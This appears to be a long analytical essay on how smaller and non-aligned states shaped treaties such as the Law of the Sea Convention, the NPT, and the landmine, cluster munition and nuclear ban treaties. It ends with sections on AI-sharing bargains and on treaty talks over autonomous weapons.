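Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of influence. A delegate who wanted little, or who agreed with the United States, could be content with a text they had done nothing to shape. On average, only about one in five of those invited to the survey replied. Another of Panke's studies, of 520 negotiations, measured conduct instead of opinion and found larger differences. Powerful states were among the most active speakers, while smaller states without a supportive regional group or an effective government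 apparatus at home spoke least, despite having an equal right to speak.

In *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, Jones and Deere Birkbeck drew on the views of more than 80 negotiators from 30 small states and concluded that small developing countries can have a decisive influence on trade talks. This gives the optimists some support, but the evidence is the negotiators' own perceptions, and people may overestimate the effect of their work.

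The very smallest states can even use their weakness. Corbett, Xu and Weller (2019), in *Norm entrepreneurship and diffusion 'from below' in international organisations*, attribute some of these states' gains to the "competent performance of vulnerability", which means skilfully presenting their exposure to outside shocks as a reason for others to help. Since 1985, for example, the World Bank has let some small island countries borrow on easy terms even though their incomes are above its usual limit. Such a concession costs the lenders little, while a great power would give up far more if it abandoned a weapon it valued.

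#### Malta and the seabed

The law of the sea shows that a small state's proposal can lead to treaty negotiations, but that the state has less influence over the outcome when others have a good alternative to the treaty. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, the ambassador of Malta, proposed that the UN treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind, so that all countries would share the proceeds of mining it. Malta had been independent for three years and had about 300,000 people. The General Assembly adopted the principle in 1970, and a treaty conference opened in 1973.

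Chairs had unusual power at the conference that negotiated the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Delegates could not agree on a first draft, so in 1975 they asked the chairs of the three main committees to write one, and all later bargaining started from what they wrote. Paul Engo of Cameroon chaired the committee on the seabed, and Tommy Koh of Singapore presided over the conference in its last two years. In April 1982 the delegates adopted the convention by 130 votes to four, with 17 abstentions.

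The United States voted against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because of its rules on seabed mining. It had already passed a law in 1980 that let its companies apply for mining licences without a treaty, and other industrial countries also stayed out. In 1994 governments rewrote the mining rules to persuade these countries to join. They dropped the limits on production and the duty to transfer mining technology to developing countries, and they reserved a seat for the world's largest economy on the council that oversees mining. Most of the other industrial countries then joined.

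The United States still has not taken its seat. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under the 1980 law.

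## What did non-aligned states obtain when the superpowers wrote the nuclear treaty?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bans nuclear weapons for all its members except those that had exploded one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The two superpowers wrote the main draft together, and other countries then got them to change it. The surviving drafts and speeches show fairly clearly who asked for what and what they received.

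### The committee and its eight non-aligned members

Governments negotiated the treaty at the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which first met in 1962. The American and Soviet delegates co-chaired it. Five members belonged to NATO and five to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, although France never took its seat. The other eight were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). Diplomats counted all eight as non-aligned, but Brazil and Mexico had signed a mutual defence pact with the United States in 1947.

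In November 1965, UN General Assembly Resolution 2028 set five principles for the treaty. It was to have no loopholes, balance the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states, be a step towards nuclear disarmament, contain workable provisions to make it effective, and leave groups of states free to set up regional nuclear-free zones. Cyprus's delegate said in the debate that the principles drew on American, Soviet and non-aligned ideas, and that Latin American countries had requested one of them.

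The eight non-aligned members relied on these principles in a joint memorandum of August 1966, which asked for concrete steps to halt the nuclear arms race and reduce stockpiles. But the hardest bargaining that followed was held in private between Moscow, which wanted to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons, and Washington, which wanted to keep its nuclear arrangements with NATO. Timerbaev (1999), a former Soviet diplomat who worked on the treaty, describes these talks in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*. Once the superpowers had settled Articles I and II, which ban the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons, no other state managed to change them.

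### What changed between the draft and the treaty

On 24 August 1967 the US and Soviet delegations submitted separate but identical drafts. The US State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) includes the text, which has eight articles. The final treaty, which the IAEA printed in full, has eleven.

| Subject | Draft of August 1967 | Treaty of 1968 | Main advocates of the change |
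|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV) | A right to develop it and to exchange information | Adds equipment and materials, and a duty to help other members, especially in developing areas | Mexico, Brazil, Nigeria, Romania |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions (Article V) | An intention in the preamble | A separate article promising the benefits at low cost | Mexico |
| Disarmament (Article VI) | An intention in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith | United Arab Republic, Mexico, Sweden |
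| Regional nuclear-free zones (Article VII) | A mention in the preamble | A separate article | Mexico |
| Amendments (Article VIII) | Bind every member once enough have ratified | Bind only members that ratify them | Romania |
| Reviews (Article VIII) | One conference, after five years | More at five-year intervals if a majority asks | Sweden |
| Duration (Article X) | Unlimited | 25 years, then a conference on how long to extend it | Italy, West Germany, Switzerland |

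Non-aligned countries can't take credit for all of this. Romania belonged to the Warsaw Pact, though it often defied Moscow, and Italy and West Germany were American allies. The phrase "inalienable right" to nuclear energy in Article IV, which developing countries still invoke, came from a Soviet proposal, according to a summary of the superpowers' talks in the NonPro Archive (2023).

The changes also differed in value. Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, argued that countries giving up nuclear experiments should share in the results of other countries' experiments. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought the "ransom" for their signatures was becoming excessive. Yet Article IV does not specify how much help any country must give. Article V, which covered peaceful nuclear explosions, turned out to be worth nothing. Engineers had hoped to use such explosions to dig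 canals, but the United States ended its programme in 1973 and, as Timerbaev notes, no country ever formally asked for the service.

Article VI was the most important addition. Mexico's version listed specific goals, including the destruction of all existing stockpiles. The superpowers kept the general idea but dropped the list, arguing that details could endanger the whole agreement. Sweden then persuaded them to specify nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race "at an early date". The article obliges every member to negotiate in good faith, but it doesn't require the nuclear powers to give up any warheads by a set date.

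The superpowers left Article III, on inspections, blank in August 1967 because they could not agree on it. Sweden proposed that inspections gradually extend to the nuclear powers' civilian sites, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*. The final article requires inspections only in non-nuclear states. The United States and Britain volunteered in December 1967 to open their civilian sites too, but their agreements with the inspectors took more than ten years to complete.

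### What they asked for and did not get

Romania wanted the nuclear powers to take concrete steps towards disarmament within five years. The Soviet Union rejected this at a Warsaw Pact meeting in March 1968. Two months later a Soviet diplomat asked the Americans whether Article VI could mention the elimination of all nuclear weapons, but he did not insist when they objected.

India, Nigeria, Romania and the United Arab Republic also wanted security guarantees. A country that gives up nuclear weapons may want two promises: that nuclear powers will not use theirs against it, and that someone will help if one does. The US State Department considered the problem too complex for the treaty. Instead, in June 1968, the Security Council welcomed a statement by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that they would seek immediate Council action to help a member under nuclear attack or threat.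 The three countries did not promise to refrain from such attacks themselves, and each could veto any Council action.

The General Assembly approved the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions. Five of the eight non-aligned committee members voted for it, while Brazil, Burma and India abstained. Thirteen of the abstentions came from Africa, and Tanzania and Zambia voted against. In an assessment published by the Wilson Center, the French government found the strongest resistance among Black African states, which had sought American concessions over South African rule in what is now Namibia. It judged the changes to the text "more apparent than real", but thought they gave delegations under heavy superpower pressure an excuse to vote yes. France was not neutral, since it disliked the treaty and did not join until 1992.

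### Why India stayed out

China exploded its first nuclear bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, explained his government's objections to the draft treaty in a September 1967 speech, printed in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967).

Trivedi argued that new countries had built nuclear weapons because the existing powers would not stop making them, so a sound treaty would halt production everywhere. He said the draft instead contained "a platitude on the one hand" and "a prohibition on the other". It also let one nuclear power help another, and China had already refused to sign. Guarantees of help did not satisfy him because he saw the danger in the arsenals themselves, which the draft allowed to grow.

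He recognised that the nuclear powers would not accept a disarmament programme, so he asked instead for a separate article affirming their resolve to disarm. Article VI roughly met this request, but India still refused to sign. The treaty had not stopped China from building more weapons, and it denied India the right to develop its own peaceful nuclear explosives, which India also wanted. The United States answered that such devices were essentially indistinguishable from bombs.

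India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. Its refusal to join the treaty may have been a principled objection to unequal terms, a way to keep the option of a bomb, or both. India was better able to stay out than most non-aligned countries because it already had reactors and a plant to extract plutonium. It lost access to foreign nuclear technology for decades as a result, but in 2008 the United States urged the main supplier countries to exempt it from their export restrictions, and they did. India gained much of the civilian trade promised to treaty members while keeping its weapons.

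### Latin America's own treaty

Latin American governments obtained a stronger security guarantee by negotiating among themselves. After the Cuban missile crisis, Mexico led talks on keeping nuclear weapons out of the region. The resulting Treaty of Tlatelolco opened for signature in Mexico City in February 1967, six months before the superpowers presented their NPT draft. It bans nuclear weapons from its members' territory, including weapons that belong to other countries.

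In a protocol to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. US Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised President Johnson to sign the protocol in February 1968, according to a note to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. All five nuclear powers had ratified it by 1979, though some added interpretations that weaken the promise. Latin America therefore had a binding version of the guarantee that the superpowers had kept out of the NPT.

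The nuclear powers gave up little by making this guarantee, because none of them planned to fight a nuclear war in Latin America. Most members of the treaty were also formal allies of the United States. Even so, it took twelve years to get the promise from all the nuclear powers, and the treaty did not fully take effect for Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, until 1994. States in Africa and the South Pacific later created their own nuclear-weapon-free zones. The United States signed similar promises to both groups in 1996 but has not ratified them.

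### The extension of 1995

Italy and West Germany had won a limit on the NPT's duration, which gave non-nuclear states leverage 25 years after it took effect. In 1995 members had to decide by majority vote whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries preferred fixed periods, so that the nuclear powers would have to show progress on disarmament each time they wanted a renewal.

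The treaty's members extended it indefinitely in May 1995, without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers agreed to disarmament goals, regular review conferences with more preparation, and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The goals included a treaty by 1996 banning all nuclear tests and early talks to ban the production of material for bombs. South Africa, which had dismantled its small arsenal, proposed the goals and helped persuade other non-aligned countries to accept the extension.

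The NPT's indefinite extension did not depend on whether the nuclear powers kept the promises that accompanied it. States finished negotiating the test-ban treaty by the deadline, but it has not entered into force. Talks on banning the production of bomb material have stalled, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. A dissatisfied member can leave the NPT on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, or it can refuse to agree to a review conference's final document.

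Non-nuclear states gave up only limited bargaining power when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in 1995. They could not have ended it, because Article X let members decide only how long to extend it. More than a hundred countries had already sponsored a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension, so its opponents would have lost a vote. Most members also wanted the treaty to last, because it helps to keep their neighbours from building nuclear weapons. But a fixed period would have given later governments another chance to bargain, perhaps with more support.

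### The review conference of 2026

Review conferences became the main place to press the nuclear powers. In 2000 the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, after pressure from the New Agenda Coalition, whose members today are Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The 2010 conference agreed on a plan of 64 actions. The next two conferences failed because the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied.

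The latest review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026, also without agreement. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never submitted the final text for adoption. The main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the American delegation insisted on this sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes from the three failures that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes.

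Non-nuclear states had lost much of what they wanted before the dispute over Iran ended the conference. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear powers worked together to strip specific disarmament steps from the draft, which shrank from 13 pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists provisions of the first draft that were removed or weakened. One recalled that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, addressing the central complaint about the 1995 bargain. Others called for binding security guarantees, a successor to New START and continued human control over nuclear weapons, a principle Biden and Xi had endorsed in Lima.

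The United States tried to remove support for the test ban, but so many countries resisted that the final draft still urged the nuclear powers to ratify it. The draft would also have required structured discussion of the nuclear powers' progress reports at the next review conference, in 2031. But the conference adopted nothing, so both gains were lost. The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force for its 191 members.

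### Did the promises change the nuclear powers' conduct?

There is a case that the superpowers curbed their nuclear arsenals after the treaty. On 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature, Washington and Moscow announced that they would negotiate limits on their missiles and missile defences. Timerbaev credits the NPT with helping to bring about the agreements that followed in 1972. He puts the two countries' combined arsenals at 60,000 to 80,000 warheads at the height of the Cold War. By January 2025, all nine nuclear-armed countries together had 12,241, according to figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

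The timing of nuclear arms cuts suggests that they depended more on relations between the superpowers than on Article VI. The superpowers had roughly 39,000 warheads in 1968 and kept adding to them for almost two decades after accepting the article. Deep cuts came only when relations improved in the late 1980s, and they have slowed or stopped as relations worsened. Britain, France and China have never negotiated limits on their arsenals. Article VI may have given governments that already wanted an agreement another reason to reach one, but there is little sign that it persuaded any government that did not want one.

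Article VI's clearer effect has been to give other countries a legal standard to cite. In 1994 the General Assembly, at the Non-Aligned Movement's initiative, asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges held unanimously in 1996 that states must negotiate on nuclear disarmament and bring the talks to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, tried to enforce this duty in 2014 by suing the nuclear-armed states. The court dismissed the cases it took up without deciding whether any state had breached the duty. Frustration with Article VI also led many non-nuclear states to write a treaty in 2017 banning nuclear weapons.

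Non-nuclear countries did gain from the NPT's main purpose, which was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is one of several reasons the number is this low, including American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb. But a country such as Kenya, which had no prospect of building one, gave up little by joining and became safer if its neighbours joined too.

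### A similar bargain for AI

Some writers favour a similar exchange for countries without frontier AI. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by the American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules, partly by controlling chips. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology. The draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues relies partly on the same exchange.

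The main difficulty is that dangerous AI is much harder to separate from useful AI than nuclear weapons are from nuclear power. Fuel for most power reactors is not enriched enough for a bomb, and inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has and how enriched it is. But the same chips can train a medical model or a military one. A model that finds software flaws can help repair a hospital's network or attack it, so a leading country that shares such a model also shares the ability to attack.

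It could instead keep the model on its own computers and let others use it remotely. Article V took a similar approach to peaceful nuclear explosions, under which the nuclear powers would have kept control of the devices and detonated them for their customers. No country came to depend on that service, but many already depend on AI models run from abroad, and the American export order of June 2026 cut them off from one within hours.

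## Do arms treaties work when the great powers stay out?

In the nuclear talks of the 1960s, smaller states accepted weak terms to keep the superpowers involved. They later worked with campaign groups to write three treaties without the agreement of the United States, China or Russia, banning antipersonnel mines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017). Members of the mine and cluster munition treaties have destroyed tens of millions of weapons. The effects on countries outside the treaties are smaller, harder to attribute and easier to reverse.

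### How supporters left the consensus forums

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near, so it can kill a farmer years after a war ends. Campaigners founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) revised their rules on mines, but they needed consensus and could agree only on restrictions. Maslen and Herby (1998), who took part in the later talks for the Red Cross, note in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that more than 40 states already wanted a total ban.

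Canada invited supporters of a ban to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the other governments by asking them to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria wrote the drafts, and a core group of states led the talks. In Brussels in June 1997, 97 states signed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban. Only states that endorsed it could vote at the final conference in Oslo.

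Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which open in the air and scatter small bombs over a wide area. Many of the bombs fail to explode and then act like mines. In November 2006, a few months after Israel used cluster munitions heavily in Lebanon, the parties to the CCW failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on them. Norway announced on the last day of their conference that it would start talks elsewhere.

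Opponents of nuclear weapons sought a treaty through the UN General Assembly. Norway, Mexico and Austria first hosted conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people and the environment. In 2016, 123 states voted in the Assembly's First Committee to negotiate a ban, and the nuclear-armed states then boycotted the talks. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against the final text and could have blocked the treaty alone if the talks had required consensus.

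The core groups and voting rules below come from Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022).

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core group | Canada, Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Netherlands, Norway, Philippines, South Africa, Switzerland | Norway, Austria, Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa |
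| Rule for decisions on substance | Two-thirds majority, never used | Two-thirds majority, never used | Two-thirds majority; adopted by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention |
| From launch to adoption | 11 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112 | 75 |
| Main absentees | United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, South Korea | United States, China, Russia, India, Brazil, Israel, Turkey, Ukraine | All nine nuclear-armed states and every NATO member |

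Canada and Norway, both middle powers in NATO, led the first two efforts, and Norway paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend the cluster munition talks. Non-aligned states contributed a chairman, many of the votes and first-hand knowledge of the weapons. Laos, where American cluster bombs from the 1960s and 1970s still kill people, took part in the cluster munition talks. African governments met in Livingstone, Zambia, shortly before the final round to support a strong ban. But India, Egypt and Singapore, all members of the Non-Aligned Movement, have joined neither treaty.

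Non-aligned states played a larger part in the nuclear ban treaty. None of its core group belonged to NATO, and most of its parties are members of the Non-Aligned Movement. They also had the least to give up, since none had nuclear weapons.

Campaigners had unusual access to the landmine treaty talks. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) reports that at least four governments included a representative of a campaign or aid group in their delegations to Oslo. By contrast, diplomats closed the final drafting sessions on the nuclear weapons ban to outside groups in 2017.

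### How voting defeated the American exceptions at Oslo

The Oslo conference opened on 1 September 1997 with a complete Austrian draft. The United States had decided to take part only two weeks earlier. It asked for five changes and insisted on all of them as the price of its signature, according to the Institute for Policy Studies, an American research group. Washington wanted:

- an exception for Korea;
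- permission to keep "mixed" systems, which scatter antipersonnel mines around anti-tank mines to protect them;
- an optional delay of nine years;
- a way out of the treaty, which Velin describes as a right to withdraw if attacked;
- a right to sign with reservations, which would let a state exempt itself from parts of the treaty.

The main military argument for keeping land mines was the defense of South Korea. North Korea had about a million soldiers near the border, and a Pentagon spokesman said mines would slow an invasion until other weapons could be used against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*.

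The conference rules allowed a vote if consensus proved impossible, and any change to the draft needed a two-thirds majority. If 90 states had voted, the United States would have needed 60 votes to amend the draft, and 31 votes against could have blocked it. African states, about a third of the participants, stayed united against exceptions. They included Angola and Mozambique, two of the most heavily mined countries in the world. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the American demands, but the United States needed far more votes than that.

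In the CCW, a country could keep its right to use mines by blocking a decision. At Oslo the draft was already a ban, so blocking changes helped the states that wanted to keep it strict. Limiting full participation to states that had signed the Brussels declaration mattered as much as the voting rule. China, Russia and India had not signed, so they could attend only as observers and could not help the United States find votes.

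American negotiators tried several ways around the problem. The draft allowed anti-tank mines to carry devices that explode if someone tampers with the mine, so the Americans proposed counting an antipersonnel mine as such a device if it lay "near" an anti-tank mine. One negotiator compared this to painting the word "dog" on a cow. According to the Arms Control Association, the delegation later dropped its request for a Korean exception and asked for a nine-year deferral, which would still have let the United States keep mines there. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned President Clinton to discuss a compromise based only on the deferral. Campaigners and the strictest governments denounced the compromise.

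On 17 September Clinton announced that the United States would not sign the treaty. Its delegation had withdrawn because it knew it would lose a vote. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, could seek the majority's view rather than consensus. He never had to call a vote, and the delegates adopted the treaty the next day.

When negotiators refused the exceptions, they lost their best chance of winning over a great power. Delegates told Velin that the exceptions would not have brought in China or Russia, so they saw little point in weakening the ban for everyone. But one senior source thought that the treaty's wording on definitions and verification had also made Russia, China and India less willing to join.

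### What the members gave up

Treaty members have a good record. Ninety-four countries have destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines, and 32 have cleared all their known minefields, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), though Greece and Ukraine have kept stocks long after their deadlines. Under the cluster munition convention, 42 countries have destroyed all the weapons they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million small bombs. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) adds that no member is confirmed to have used, made or transferred the weapons since joining. Both organisations campaign for the treaties, but governments also report these figures officially.

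It is harder to establish how much of this the treaties caused, because countries chose whether to join, and some that did may have been ready to scrap the weapons anyway. Belarus offers better evidence than most. A Russian ally, it inherited millions of Soviet mines that were dangerous and expensive to destroy. It joined the treaty in 2003 and, with money from the European Union, finished destroying about 3.4 million of them in 2017, nine years after its deadline. Without the treaty, it would have had less reason to do the work and less chance of finding someone to pay for it.

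Casualty figures are weaker evidence. In 1997 the usual estimate was that mines killed or maimed 26,000 people a year. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual report, counts recorded cases and found about 9,000 in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013. The count then rose to 7,093 in 2020, fell to about 4,700 in 2022 and rose again to 6,929 in 2025, according to figures published by the Russian news site The Insider (2026). The 1997 estimate is not comparable with the later counts, and many injuries in wars go unrecorded.

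Wars explain much of the change. Casualties fell partly because fighting ended in Angola and Cambodia and donors paid for clearance, and rose again with the wars in Syria and Myanmar. The totals also include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover, and from mines that armed groups make themselves. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, the most since 2011, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Myanmar and Syria, both outside the treaty, had half of all casualties in 2025. Both have also had long civil wars, so treaty membership is only one of the differences between them and safer countries.

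### Did the treaties change countries that never joined?

More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. By 2025 the campaign listed 12 that made them or reserved the right to, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be producing them. Legal trade also shrank, but the United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused that decision. The same public concern probably contributed to both.

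American policy came close to the Mine Ban Treaty's rules for many years. The United States last used antipersonnel mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 President Obama limited any future use to Korea. Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) argued that the treaty had changed what even non-members regard as acceptable. But American forces also had few wars in which mines would have been useful, so the treaty's effect is hard to isolate. President Trump removed Obama's limit in 2020. President Biden restored it in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024.

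The great powers accepted a weaker rule, but it has not restrained them much better. The United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan all belong to the revised CCW protocol of 1996, which restricts how armies may use mines. Russia has nevertheless mined large areas of Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that Russian forces have dropped mines from converted commercial drones near Kherson, and that dozens of civilians have died.

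The difference between members and non-members is clearer for cluster munitions. UN News (2025) reported that 18 countries had stopped making them, all members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions except Argentina. All ten countries known to have used them in the previous 15 years were outside the convention. The convention therefore seems to restrain its members much more than other countries. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, including 927 in Ukraine, up from 314 recorded in 2024.

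Among non-members, diplomatic support for the convention is more widespread than restraint in practice. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 non-members, voted for the General Assembly's annual resolution in favour of the convention, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). The United States voted against the resolution for the first time, joining Russia.

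#### Banks and manufacturers

Investors put pressure on manufacturers in countries that had not joined the treaties. Norway's state pension fund sold its shares in Singapore Technologies Engineering in 2002 because the company made mines, and in 2009 it excluded the American company Textron because of cluster munitions. The Singaporean company announced in 2015 that it no longer made either weapon, and Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, said in 2016 that it would stop too. But Textron attributed its decision to falling orders and the political climate, and the US government had just halted deliveries to Saudi Arabia, so the treaty and the investors were at most part of the reason.

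A large customer can quickly undo this kind of success. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions. In September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make them for the US Defense Department, and production has resumed.

### The members that left

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and the last departure took effect in February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries belong to NATO and border Russia, and all cited the threat from it. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munition convention, in March 2025. No non-aligned state has left either treaty.

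Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's purchase would equal more than a quarter of all the mines members have destroyed since the treaty began.

Ukraine cannot leave the mine ban treaty in the same way. A member that is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice ends stays bound until the conflict is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia. The treaty does not permit suspension, and Ukraine has since made and used mines, including types that drones drop. In 1997 the delegates at Oslo refused a United States request for a right to withdraw if attacked, but that refusal did not keep Ukraine from using mines after it was invaded.

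Sceptics can argue from this that members kept their promises while they felt safe. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, when a Russian attack seemed unlikely. The campaign's director, Tamar Gabelnick, doubts that mines would help the departing states much, because drones dominate the fighting in Ukraine. She also points to Lebanon, which recently joined the treaty during a conflict. Over the past two years, the treaty has gained three members (Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga) but lost more than three.

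Members of the cluster munition convention may soon face a test too. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress about a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine, partly through Bulgarian companies. Bulgaria is a member, and the convention forbids it to help anyone transfer such weapons.

### A nuclear ban without nuclear weapons states

The nuclear ban took effect in January 2021, and no country has given up a warhead because of it. Its parties held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Forty-six countries that have not signed the treaty came as observers.

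The parties adopted a declaration, which the much larger review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed to do in May. Agreement was easier for them because the governments that disagreed most were absent. They warned that AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems could increase the danger, and called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members had removed similar language from their own draft.

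The most practical result was a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by more than 2,000 nuclear tests with governments and organisations willing to help them. The programme is voluntary, as PeaceLink's *Proibizione armi nucleari* (2026) notes, and the parties postponed the trust fund that would have given it dedicated funding.

Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had affected the nuclear powers even though they stayed away. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans a week earlier, and France had just extended compensation for victims of its tests. The timing suggests a connection, but British veterans had campaigned for decades, starting long before the treaty. Some investors have also responded. In January 2018, six months after the treaty's adoption, the large Dutch pension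 fund ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons. But such sales put little pressure on nuclear weapons work, because governments pay for it.

### Would the same method work for autonomous weapons?

In 2022, Human Rights Watch cited the three treaties to argue that talks on autonomous weapons should move out of the CCW. It believed the treaties had succeeded because the participants shared a goal, could vote, set a deadline and let campaigners and affected countries take part. In response to concerns that great powers would be absent, it said that any state could join such talks, and that a strong treaty would stigmatise the worst weapons even for states that stayed out.

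One objection is that mines were easy to give up. They are cheap and simple, and even the Pentagon claimed only that they would slow an attack. Autonomy may be worth far more to an army. A drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams the radio link to its operator, so a country that renounced such drones could lose battles against one that still used them.

Supporters of a ban can answer that military value is partly a matter of opinion. Most armies regarded mines as ordinary equipment until campaigners questioned them. A 1996 Red Cross study, endorsed by serving and retired officers, found that antipersonnel mines had seldom decided a battle and often injured the troops that laid them. But opinion can change back, as it has in Poland, and the war in Ukraine is giving armies daily reasons to want more autonomy in their weapons.

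Verification is the harder problem. Officials can count mines and blow them up in front of witnesses. A drone that requires a person's approval for each attack may need only new software to attack without it, and its owner could reinstall the old software before an inspection. Any step a member took under an autonomous weapons treaty would be harder to confirm than the destruction of 55 million mines.

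The landmine talks offer a partial answer. Germany wanted detailed verification, while the Red Cross urged governments not to let that issue delay a clear ban. Maslen and Herby point out that earlier bans had no verification and that most states still observed them. Two major powers voted against the 1899 ban on bullets that expand in the body, and some states took decades to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas.

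That precedent is less helpful than it looks, because gas, bullets and mines leave evidence of what they are. A drone strike may look the same whether a person or a program chose the target, which is why nobody could establish what the Kargu-2 did in Libya. A treaty could require members to keep records of each attack and show them to investigators. It could not require this of a country that had refused to join, and secret violations would do little harm to that country's reputation.

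The treaty might still be useful without the great powers if it included the countries that export drones. Turkey and Iran are not great powers, but their drones have been important in Libya and Sudan. Human Rights Watch says that two thirds of the producers and users of cluster munitions took part in the talks on banning them. However, Turkey and Iran are among the 18 countries that stayed outside that convention and still make the weapons or reserve the right to. Drones are a more valuable export for both countries than cluster munitions.

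Negotiators could also try to prevent withdrawals like those of 2025 by letting members use a banned weapon against an enemy that uses it first. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others reserved this right when they joined the 1925 gas protocol. The reservation made it easier for threatened countries to join, and fear of retaliation is one reason the European armies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. A similar clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons might keep a country like Finland from leaving, but members would have to develop the weapons and keep them ready in order to retaliate.

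## What have smaller states achieved in the talks on autonomous weapons?

Smaller states have moved the talks on autonomous weapons from open-ended discussion to drafting an international instrument, but they have not won a promise that it will be legally binding. Nearly all the talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose member states decide by consensus. Supporters of a treaty have therefore used votes in the UN General Assembly to put pressure on the CCW talks in Geneva.

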